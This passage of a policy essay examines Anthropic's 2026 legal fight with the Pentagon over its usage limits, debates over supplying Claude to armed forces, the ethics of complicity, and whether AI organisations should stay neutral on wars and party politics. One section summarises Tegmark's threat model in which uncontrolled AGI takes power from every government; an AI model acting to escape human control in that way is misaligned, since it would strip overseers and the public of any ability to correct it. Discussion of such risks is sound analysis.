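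Under the 2018 act, a contractor may have to keep Claude out of its work on Pentagon contracts, but it can generally go on using it elsewhere, such as in its payroll office. As of mid-October, Steptoe noted, the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly, although it had already told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products.

The damage could have been much greater. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own estimates, and it had a reason to stress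 the harm, but the government offered little evidence against them beyond news of Anthropic's later growth.

Lin gave that growth little weight because her March injunction had already blocked most of the measures. The same caution applies to the company's stock market debut on 19 November, when its shares closed well above the offer price and CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could prosper without the Pentagon. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts might have lost customers it couldn't replace in the 23 days between the designation and the injunction.

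Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's products while the Pentagon was excluding them. In April the company offered agencies its new model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. A supplier with a product this useful is in a stronger position to refuse some uses, but Mythos's usefulness didn't persuade the Pentagon to accept the red lines.

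By refusing, Anthropic avoided having to supply Claude for the two disputed uses. The Pentagon could still pursue them with other models, since rivals accepted the "lawful use" terms, though OpenAI negotiated limits. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides fought mainly over who could set the limits, and the refusal may not have prevented any operation.

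### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. In the petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes, the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

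The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, Law360). That is hard to accept, because the ruling may affect every AI company that sells to the armed forces. A Trump-aligned think tank had already urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If judges accept this argument, AI companies that warn the public about their technology will be giving the government evidence to use against them.

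Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. These reversals show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it has let similar rulings stand. It hadn't announced a decision by 20 November. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon can still refuse to buy Claude, but it would need another legal basis to make its contractors do the same.

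## Supplying armed forces or refusing to

Anthropic went to court to keep selling to the government on its own terms. Some critics had argued since 2024 that a company worried about catastrophe shouldn't sell to armed forces at all. They disagree with Anthropic's defenders about the morality of helping to kill and about the factual question of what an army does after a supplier refuses.

### The Palantir partnership

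In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) quotes a list of stated uses that includes reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations". In a war, those decisions could include choosing a target.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, thought the Palantir deal showed that Anthropic's talk of safety was empty. Slashdot's *Claude AI To Process Secret Government Data Through New Palantir Deal* quotes her comment on X: "Look at how they care so much about 'existential risks to humanity.'"

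A safety researcher at Anthropic argued on LessWrong that concern about AI catastrophe was a reason to make the deal. The researcher wrote that the US government will be one of the most important actors in any such catastrophe, and that refusing to sell to it will not keep it from getting AI. The researcher was comfortable with intelligence analysis but thought some military uses would need much more thought. The post also argued that people worried about catastrophe lose sight of it when they also try to rule out every way a government might misuse a model. The researcher wrote in a personal capacity but had shown the post to Anthropic first.

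A frequent critic of Anthropic mostly agreed, because they didn't expect intelligence analysis or military technology to lead to catastrophe. They worried more that defence work would cloud the company's judgement and make it harder for the public to hold it to account. Another person thought there was only about a 15% chance that ordinary training methods could make powerful AI safe. But they argued that if those methods do work, what companies train their models to do will matter a great deal, and training them to help kill people looks dangerous. This objection applies more to custom military models than to the ordinary Claude.

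Other replies concerned the people Claude might help to harm. One critic imagined the United States giving a pro-American dictator a list of names compiled by Claude, which he then uses to torture and kill tens of thousands of union supporters, and asked whether the researcher would then call the partnership a mistake. The critic also pointed out that the researcher's beliefs happened to be ones that didn't put the researcher's job at risk. The critic later admitted to having opened too confrontationally.

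People also disagreed about what would have happened without the deal. One person thought the NSA would train its own language model. Someone replied that this might be better, because the NSA wouldn't sell the model to other countries or persuade engineers in San Francisco that such work was respectable. Another person expected that if the leading companies stayed out, slow procurement would delay military AI by two years or more.

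The only commenter on one EA Forum repost of the news concluded that Anthropic understood AI safety as preventing unintended harm, which leaves out harm that a customer intends. This is roughly the same disagreement as the one over whether Lavender is a safety problem, but about a company's sales.

### The case for supplying

Supporters of supplying armed forces argue that democracies need the best AI for their defence, that a careful supplier makes military use safer, that access brings influence, and that a less careful company will make the sale if a careful one refuses.

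Amodei defends the first premise most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks that if only one state's armed forces had it, no other state could defend itself. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a state, since its AI might learn to find submarines or hack the satellites that detect launches. Other countries would need AI of similar ability to build defences against its drones and cyberattacks. Because each generation of AI can help design the next, a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead of China, and gives this as Anthropic's reason for supplying the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies.

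Amodei ranks democracies that lead in AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few people to operate that a government could get around the usual safeguards against using its army at home. He compares a well-armed democracy to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. He supports using AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rejects mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda outright. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice have legitimate uses, but asks for extreme care with both.

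His argument is about AI far more capable than the Claude that Palantir offered in 2024. It supports today's contracts only if armed forces need years of practice before such AI arrives, which is plausible. It is also little help in judging a particular operation. Venezuela had no AI that threatened the United States, so defending Claude's reported part in the raid there requires another reason.

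An essay in Current Affairs disputes that the United States is a safe recipient of military AI. It accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" in which good democracies have to stop bad autocracies. It also accuses him of handing a terrible power to a military under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei could answer that he had warned about democratic governments too, but his safeguards depend on the government accepting limits, and the Pentagon's reaction to two of those limits gives the critic some support.

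A careful company that supplies armed forces can test a model on realistic tasks, warn the customer about its weaknesses, and refuse the worst uses. It may also give up revenue. Amodei says Anthropic lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On a classified network, however, the supplier sees little of what its customer does. Better products also get more use. If a company halves the error rate of a targeting tool and the army then attacks three times as many targets, the number of mistaken attacks rises by 50%.

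### Tegmark's case against racing for a lead

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute rejects the idea that democracies should race for a lead. In October 2024, his essay *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (Tegmark, 2024) answered an earlier essay by Amodei. Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies, an "entente", secure the supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and use it to achieve military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals preferred joining to competing.

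Tegmark's objection depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argues as follows:

1. If the United States races to build AGI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. Companies will probably learn to build AGI before anyone learns to control it.
3. AGI that nobody controls will take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.

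Tegmark calls this arms race a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He recommends developing "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, but would hold back AGI until its developers could quantify the risk, as engineers must for a jet engine. He gives a jet engine's failure rate as below 0.0001% per hour.

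The essay is a weaker argument against military contracts than its title suggests. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because, he argues, military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology. By that standard, Anthropic could supply Claude for intelligence work without joining the race he fears. His reason is too generous to the armed forces, since leaders can lose control of a system without wanting to. The stronger link between his argument and the contracts is political, because companies that present themselves to a government as defenders of democracy against China will find it harder to tell that government that everybody should slow down. The financial link is weak, because a contract worth up to $200 million is small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion.

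Amodei's supporters ask why China would hold back. Tegmark replies that the two countries don't need an agreement first. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party would not want to let a Chinese company build something that would remove the party from power, and that the US government has the same reason to restrain its own companies. Once both governments had done so, they would want the rest of the world to follow. This works only if leaders in both countries believe that AGI would be uncontrollable, because a leader who thinks his own engineers can control it has every reason to continue.

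The main disagreement is probably over whether loss of control over AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger, as one reader of the essay pointed out. The reader gave Amodei's own probability of doom from AI as 5–25%, but guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those numbers will accept some extra risk of losing control in exchange for a democratic lead, but Tegmark won't, because he thinks loss of control is the default outcome of a race. Two people who both fear catastrophe can therefore disagree about arming the same government.

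Tegmark has since described a split among people who identify with AI safety. In his account, one camp believes superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group should be the one to build it. The argument for supplying armed forces has the same form, and both arguments depend heavily on whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

### Complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits, by contributing to it. Suppose an army destroys a family's home because its software had ranked the house as a weapons store. An engineer who adapted the software to rank targets for that army contributed directly. A manager who sold a general-purpose model to the army's contractor, knowing that the contractor did targeting work, contributed in a foreseeable way. A university researcher who studies speech recognition on a defence grant may have contributed nothing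 to the attack, but benefits from the military funding system that paid for it.

Most people would blame the engineer more than the researcher. What each person knew also matters. If the manager had seen tests in which the model often misidentified houses, and the engineer hadn't, the manager might deserve more blame despite being further from the attack.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) write mainly about the position of AI researchers. Both work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and presented the paper at a workshop on AI and peace. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who help sustain an unjust system, or benefit from it, without controlling it or doing the harm themselves. The term isn't meant to assign guilt. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want AI researchers to notice their position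 and use whatever power it gives them.

Their evidence is mostly about money and institutions. They cite a finding that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95% of the federal total. Potential value can differ from money spent, so the rise may overstate how quickly the work grew. They also cite a study of the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023, which found that some programmes labelled "basic research" asked applicants to build long-term relationships with the department or to train students for the defence workforce. In their view, the label gives scientists moral cover while bringing them into a military programme.

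Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend that researchers refuse military funding and collaborations when they can, and seek money from civilian grants, foundations or crowdfunding instead. They say researchers who can't avoid military money should examine what their work contributes to and look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action. They also encourage unions, coalitions with disarmament groups, critical discussion at conferences, and research methods that give more weight to the experience of the people a technology affects. They recognise that a tenured professor can refuse more safely than a student on a visa.

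The word "sabotage" is unfortunate because the examples given of direct action are petitions, strikes, sit-ins and whistleblowing, none of which damages software. If a researcher actually sabotaged a targeting model by secretly making it worse, civilians could die from its mistakes.

The paper shows convincingly that military money and AI research have long been closely tied, but researchers can't decide from that alone which ties to cut. Nearly everyone in AI is implicated to some degree, and so are taxpayers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia start from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. A reader who thinks Ukraine is right to defend itself could accept everything they say about funding and still decide that some of these ties are worth having.

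### If a rival will sell anyway

Suppliers often defend a sale by saying that a rival would have made it instead. This is a weak defence against complicity, since a hired killer isn't innocent just because the client could have hired someone else. But refusing the sale may still not prevent any deaths, so the argument matters more to people who judge a sale by its consequences.

In an invented example, a careful company refuses to sell an army a targeting tool. There is a 90% chance that a rival supplies one after six months, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If the careful company had sold the tool, the army would have used it for the next 24 months. After the refusal, the expected use over that period is 90% of 18 months, or 16.2 months. The refusal therefore prevents 7.8 months of use, about a third of the total. Over five years it would prevent 11.4 months out of 60, or 19%, because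 the six-month delay is a smaller share of the longer period.

The rival's tool may be worse. Suppose the careful company's tool would cause ten extra wrongful deaths a month compared with the army's old methods, or 240 in two years. For refusal to lead to more deaths than that, the rival's tool would have to cause about 15 extra a month. Over five years, a little over 12 a month would be enough. So the argument for selling is stronger when the army will use the tool for a long time and the rival is much more careless. If the tool saved lives compared with the old methods, even the delay caused by refusing would lead to deaths.

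Suppliers that refuse together can change the odds that another company steps in. Suppose four companies could build the tool, and each one that hasn't refused has the same independent chance of stepping in. If one refuses, a 90% chance that at least one of the other three steps in implies a chance of about 54% for each. The delay is still six months.

| Companies that refuse | Chance that another steps in | Expected months of use in two years | Months of use prevented |
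|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 90% | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| Two of four | 78% | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Three of four | 54% | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| All four | 0% | 0 | 24 |

The second company to refuse prevents only about two more months of use, while the fourth prevents nearly ten. A joint refusal is therefore hard to start, because the companies that refuse first lose the contract and achieve little unless the others follow. A pledge that takes effect only when every company has signed would help, though rivals that agree not to sell might break competition law. The chances also wouldn't be independent in practice, because the Pentagon could offer the last remaining company a lot of money or threaten it.

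Even four refusals might not stop the army, which could build its own tool or adapt an open model, one whose developer lets others run and change it. Once the army has its own copy of an open model, it doesn't need the developer's continuing consent. In May 2026 the Pentagon made an agreement with Nvidia that centres on the Nemotron family of open models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

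### What happened when Anthropic refused

The events of 2026 resemble the example in some ways. A rival came forward even faster, since OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the blacklisting, according to Tom's Hardware. Deploying other models took longer. Valinsky (2026) writes in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Claude had until recently been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection AI, for "lawful operational use". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September, roughly seven months after the refusal, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

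The Pentagon kept using Claude during those months while other suppliers prepared, and Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition so that no military operation would suffer. Anthropic therefore gave up the delay that accounts for most of the effect of refusing in the example. It had good reason to, since a sudden withdrawal could have endangered soldiers and would have confirmed the Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto. It also wasn't trying to deprive the armed forces of AI in general.

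The Pentagon may have lost some quality in its AI tools. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. But the next refusal will probably have less effect. The same article reports that newer AI companies could now get onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer, and that the Pentagon wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier.

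It is less clear whether other companies have supplied the Pentagon for the two uses Anthropic refused. TechSpot reports that several of the new suppliers say their technology won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If they can hold the Pentagon to that, Anthropic's refusal was more widely shared than it seemed in February. But "lawful operational use" may override their assurances, in which case they have sold the Pentagon technology for the uses Anthropic refused.

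### Influence from inside since 2024

A supplier might hope to influence its customer's policy as well as how its own product is used. The July 2025 contracts offered a way to do so, since records obtained by The Intercept show that the companies agreed both to advise the Pentagon and to build prototypes for it.

The best evidence of influence is in the terms of later deals. OpenAI negotiated a limit on analysing commercially bought data about Americans, which goes beyond what agencies think the law requires. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the government accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. But OpenAI added the data limit after a public backlash, so people outside the company may deserve some of the credit.

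Anthropic had been on the classified network longest but still couldn't keep its terms in place. The Pentagon also didn't accept its offer to collaborate on making autonomous weapons more reliable, the kind of joint safety work that access should make possible. According to a February article in Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took an approach from Anthropic after the Venezuela raid as disapproval of how the military had used Claude, and passed the details to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having raised concerns about particular operations with the Pentagon or its industry partners. Whichever account is right, a supplier that fears such a reaction will ask fewer questions, even ordinary ones.

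The armed forces have changed the companies' rules more than the reverse. When the Palantir partnership began, Anthropic's exceptions for government customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis but not malicious cyber operations or the design or use of weapons. By February 2026, Claude was being used for operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. Someone in the 2024 LessWrong discussion had warned against treating usage policies as commitments, and expected Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough. Money may not have been the reason for the change, since Amodei had argued for arming democracies all along.

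Blueprint for Free Speech's *Military turn from major AI labs threatens race to the bottom* describes similar reversals across the industry. Each company that drops a limit on military use makes it harder for its competitors to keep theirs. This race among suppliers could speed up the race among armies if it gets less thoroughly tested products into the field sooner.

A company that sells to the armed forces can also lose its independence. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the dispute directly threatened Palantir's operations, because its main AI platform relies on the best available models. A customer that depends on a supplier has a reason to control it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that a company building something comparable to nuclear weapons must accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it. Wiblin replied that a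 government's reaction can be predictable and still be wrong. He added that officials who really feared private military power would have regulated the whole industry, whereas these officials punished one company and offered its competitors looser terms. If Thompson is right, staying out of defence work wouldn't have protected Anthropic for long, because the government would eventually have sought control of its models anyway.

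The AI safety communities may also lose some independence. A commenter on Wiblin's episode said they knew nobody in effective altruism who sided with the government, and had seen many people there become less and less critical of Anthropic because it was standing up to an obvious bully. Those people may find it harder to object the next time the company loosens a rule.

Some researchers try to influence the armed forces without selling them anything. According to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), Heather Roff wrote the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI in 2019 and is now a senior research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that serves the US Navy. A researcher at the US Army War College helped write the 2025 proposal for technical rules on military AI. Its writers expected armies to keep AI weapons and wanted the weapons to have to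 pass tests.

Working on the rules has an advantage over working for a supplier, because a good rule applies to every company's product and stays in place when the Pentagon changes contractors. An adviser also has no sales to lose, though a career in defence brings its own pressure to agree. But the Pentagon can ignore advice as easily as it can replace a supplier. Roff's principles didn't stop Hegseth from demanding models without usage limits about six years later. Because the principles are public, outsiders can at least compare them with what the Pentagon does, which they can't do with advice given in a classified meeting.

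## Neutrality in wars and party politics

An adviser who hopes to influence the Pentagon has an obvious reason not to criticise the president in public. Researchers and non-profits have similar reasons for staying out of party politics and out of arguments about particular wars. People call all of this neutrality, but the word covers four separate policies:

- Party neutrality means backing no political party or candidate.
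- Neutrality between states means backing no side in a war or an international rivalry.
- Institutional silence means that an organisation takes no position but lets its members take one.
- Technical confinement means publishing findings about how a system works and leaving others to judge whether anyone should use it.

An organisation can follow one of these policies and break another. Anthropic sold Claude to the US government under both President Biden and President Trump, so it didn't choose its customers by party. But it has never claimed to be neutral between states. In its February statement, which Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic* quotes at length, Anthropic sides with the United States and Ukraine.

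The human-rights groups that took neither side in Anthropic's lawsuit were not neutral about the war in Iran. They warned that the use of Claude could expose Anthropic's officers and US officials to prosecution for war crimes (Abolitionist Law Center, *Human rights, tech justice organizations urge court*, 2026). AI Now's proposed moratorium on military AI goes well beyond technical findings, but as written it applies equally to every army.

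The Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court signed in a personal capacity, according to Fortune's *Google OpenAI employees back Anthropic legal fight military use of AI* (2026), so their brief didn't commit either employer. Similarly, the EA Forum hosts *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an appeal on behalf of a Democratic politician who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, but hosting the post doesn't mean the forum endorses him.

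### Reasons to stay neutral

The most practical argument for party neutrality is that it preserves access to officials. Political donations in the United States are public, and an administration may not want to hire someone who gave money to the other party. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* cites several people in AI governance who said that donations of less than $10 had ruled people out of policy jobs.

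Another EA Forum post, *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, advises people who might work in a Republican administration not to donate to politics at all, unless they would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a political appointment under a Democrat. It advises those people to donate only to Republicans, which protects their access to a Republican administration but gives up neutrality.

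Someone in the discussion about Bores replied that people far overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially in the next three years. That is a good answer for most individual donors, but a weaker one for an organisation that regularly briefs both parties. People can also give up more to keep access than it is worth. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding?* raises the concern that effective altruists will drop their work on foreign aid and vaccines to keep their influence over AI policy.

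Neutrality between states makes it easier for researchers in rival countries to work together. A Chinese engineer may be free to attend a workshop on testing models, but not if its hosts have just condemned China's policy on Taiwan. Critics can reply that such workshops keep everyone talking about civilian chatbots while both countries' armed forces adopt AI. This is a good objection to avoiding military AI altogether, but a weaker one to keeping quiet about who is right in a particular conflict, since engineers from both countries could still discuss how to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

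Neutrality can also hold a group together when its members disagree about a war. The best evidence comes from AI ethics researchers. *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war* (Goldman, 2023) reports that nearly 200 people signed an open letter on Gaza from the "Responsible AI Community" in November 2023. The signatories, who included Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, condemned Israel's violence against Palestinians and the use of AI to make killing more efficient, and called for an end to defence contracts with Israel. They didn't mention the Israeli hostages or condemn Hamas for its attack on 7 October.

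Israeli researchers in the same field felt abandoned. "We felt betrayed," said Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, describing the weeks after the attack. Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University said that people now reviewed Israelis' papers as if they were fighting on social media. Talia Ringer, an Israeli-American computer scientist who broadly shared the signatories' politics, lost close friends.

Institutional silence might not have prevented this break. Ringer didn't find the letter "too objectionable" and blamed the break mostly on what colleagues had posted about the Hamas attack. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum objected that the letter didn't condemn the massacre. The signatories could have condemned it and still opposed AI targeting, though people who thought Israel needed such systems would have objected anyway.

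Another reason for neutrality is limited expertise. In *EA thoughts from Israel-Hamas war*, an EA Forum discussion, one participant suggested deferring to the UN on whether a ceasefire would do more good than harm. They asked whether anyone on the forum was better placed than the Secretary-General to judge the war's wider effects. Someone guessed that the answer was yes, because the Secretary-General faces so much political pressure. Training in machine learning doesn't help anyone settle this disagreement.

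But people who lack expertise on a war may still know a lot about one part of it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology about domestic surveillance, a subject both organisations know well (ACLU, 2026). Similarly, a safety researcher could say how often a model mistranslates Arabic without taking a view on a ceasefire.

American charity law gives non-profits a narrower reason for caution. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying, but it may still criticise a weapon or a war. *Politics is an EA blindspot* adds that charities can get around the limits more easily than many people realise, at moderate cost. Many advocacy groups pair the charity with a 501(c)(4) organisation, which has more freedom in politics.

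### Reasons to speak

If an army already uses a targeting system and the people who understand its flaws say nothing, the army will probably keep using it. Silence therefore tends to favour whoever has the technology. An essay in Current Affairs argues that military funding encourages this silence. Most AI conferences require researchers to comment on the potential harms of their work, but the essay argues that researchers with military funding are unlikely to list death and mass surveillance, because those are what the funder wants. It mentions more than 20 Pentagon contracts at Carnegie Mellon University, which shows that such funding is common but not that any researcher there kept quiet because of it.

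The best defense of staying silent is that silence matters only if speaking out would have changed something. A small non-profit that condemns an air campaign may lose a donor without preventing any strikes. This defense is less convincing when many small groups use it, because officials might have listened if all of them had spoken out together.

Sticking to technical questions can also favour whoever has the technology. In the March 2026 newsletter *Why are we using chatbots in warfare?*, the podcast host Alix accepts that there is a time for technical debate, but argues that people should stop debating which company's safeguards are slightly better and say plainly that they don't want language models directing lethal force. An engineer could answer that if the armed forces are going to use the models anyway, details such as an error rate may affect who dies. Both can be right, but an engineer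 who discusses only error rates may leave officials thinking that a low enough rate is the only condition for using the models.

Critics also say that supposedly neutral people are selective about whom they criticise. Current Affairs says that the AI field feels free to criticise China, Russia and North Korea but never includes the Pentagon in its warnings about "bad actors". The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund but then objected on principle when the US armed forces wanted something.

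A group can reply that it isn't obliged to treat all governments alike. Amodei thinks democracies should lead in AI, and someone who agrees with him can consistently sell to the US government and refuse to sell to the Chinese government. Taking a government's money is also different from building it a surveillance system, although an investor may expect influence. Many groups could also say that they speak where they are most likely to be heard, but an American organisation that follows this rule should criticise the Pentagon more often than the Chinese army.

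The last argument is that people may stop trusting a field that claims to protect them if it says nothing when AI helps to kill them. One participant in the EA Forum discussion of Gaza angrily accused the community of talking about "AI safety" while armies used AI to kill Palestinians. Speaking out can also lose trust. Dan Kotliar, who studies Israeli AI ethics at the University of Haifa, had treated several of the Gaza letter's signatories and their institutions as a gold standard, but after the letter he no longer thought that people in technology could see them that way. A field probably keeps more trust by applying the same standard to both sides than by always speaking out or never doing so.

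### Gaza, Ukraine, Iran and the Anthropic dispute

The public responses on Gaza came largely from AI ethics researchers. They included the open letter and AI Now's criticism of Lavender. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter sceptical of AI, wrote that Israel's Gospel system was meant to widen the range of targets and linked the system to strikes on universities, banks and government offices.

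The letter's signatories claimed that AI had "led to strikes against over 11,000 targets" in about five weeks. To support that number, they would have needed to know how many of the targets software had helped select. Goldberg also disagreed with them about the effects, and thought AI surveillance had probably saved many Palestinian lives by preventing attacks that would have led to Israeli retaliation. Neither side had published test results that could settle the disagreement.

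One search for statements on Gaza by AI safety organisations found none, though a single search can miss some. Individual members did discuss the war. EA Forum's *Armed conflict* page lists a post on how to help people in Palestine and Israel effectively and another with reflection questions on Gaza. In the long discussion of the war, participants argued mainly about civilian deaths, Israeli politics and the UN's bias. The person who raised AI targeting also called the Hamas attack a "resistance raid", and others responded to that phrase. It is hard to discuss the software separately from the war in such an argument.

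The forum page lists a post about support for Ukraine and targeted sanctions. Founders Pledge used Ukrainian drone costs as evidence about future weapons, which fits technical confinement. Anthropic openly supported Ukraine's defence. Shira Eisenberg, an AI engineer who criticised the Gaza letter, pointed out that AI also translates intercepted Russian messages in Ukraine. Her example tests the position of the letter's signatories, who condemned AI "for warmaking" in general. Someone who accepts AI in Ukraine's defence but rejects it in Gaza needs a reason based on the wars themselves, such as self-defence or the number of civilian deaths.

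NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* points out that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis just before the war with Iran. The two subjects became hard to separate. Alix complained that the "telenovela" between OpenAI and Anthropic had become the story instead of the war. She also suggested that opposition was weak because funding cuts and burnout had severely weakened the human-rights and digital-rights groups that would normally have fought the use of language models in war.

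The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* makes a similar complaint from the political right, that the dispute distracts from what the armed forces do with Claude. Both are correct that Anthropic's red lines don't cover the main reported use of Claude in Iran. Still, much of what the public knows about Claude's military role came out through the dispute.

Organisations found it much easier to speak about the dispute itself, because they could support Anthropic without taking a position on any war. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) brought together digital-rights campaigners and the libertarian Cato Institute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, said in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon's power over supply chains "deserves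 serious respect" and argued only that Congress had set conditions on its use. TPAF, a taxpayers' group, also supported Anthropic on free-speech grounds, according to its *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic*.

In October, 17 former security officials also asked for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they served in administrations of both parties, though the best known, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democratic presidents. A hostile official could easily dismiss their brief as partisan, but would find it harder to dismiss the Foundation for American Innovation's brief that way.

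### The attack on effective altruism

Hegseth tried to make the dispute about ideology from the start. In his announcement of 27 February, reproduced in full in the EA Forum post *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also called the company's terms of service "defective altruism". But according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, although many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement.

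Several forum commenters were delighted, and one said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another, who thought the designation unjustified, called this reaction virtue signalling. They said that effective altruism already had an image problem with about half of the American political spectrum, and that AI alignment didn't have to be one of the issues dividing it from Trump's supporters. Others replied that an effective movement has to be able to tell unwelcome truths, and that courting Trump's supporters would fail anyway. Someone asked the critic what effective altruists should do differently.

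The critic had a point about the movement's image. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. One participant in the forum discussion on politics said that nobody could coherently be an effective altruist and support Trump. Another reported that the movement's main funder was one of the ten largest donors in the 2024 US elections. An organisation can stay strictly neutral between parties and still look partisan because of its donors and its members' posts.

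Looking partisan was probably not what hurt Anthropic. It had served the Trump administration, and a forum participant noted that it had even denied objecting to the Venezuela operation. By December 2025, before the quarrel became public, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform was already arguing that effective altruists would leave America weaker and China stronger. More neutrality might have softened the attacks, but the disagreement itself was enough to cause them.

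The attacks resumed in September 2026, when several AI leaders called for slower development. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael told Fox News that the movement's ideology was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called groups linked to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

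Forlini reports a fear that the campaign could divide the two parties on AI rules, where they had started to agree. The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began.

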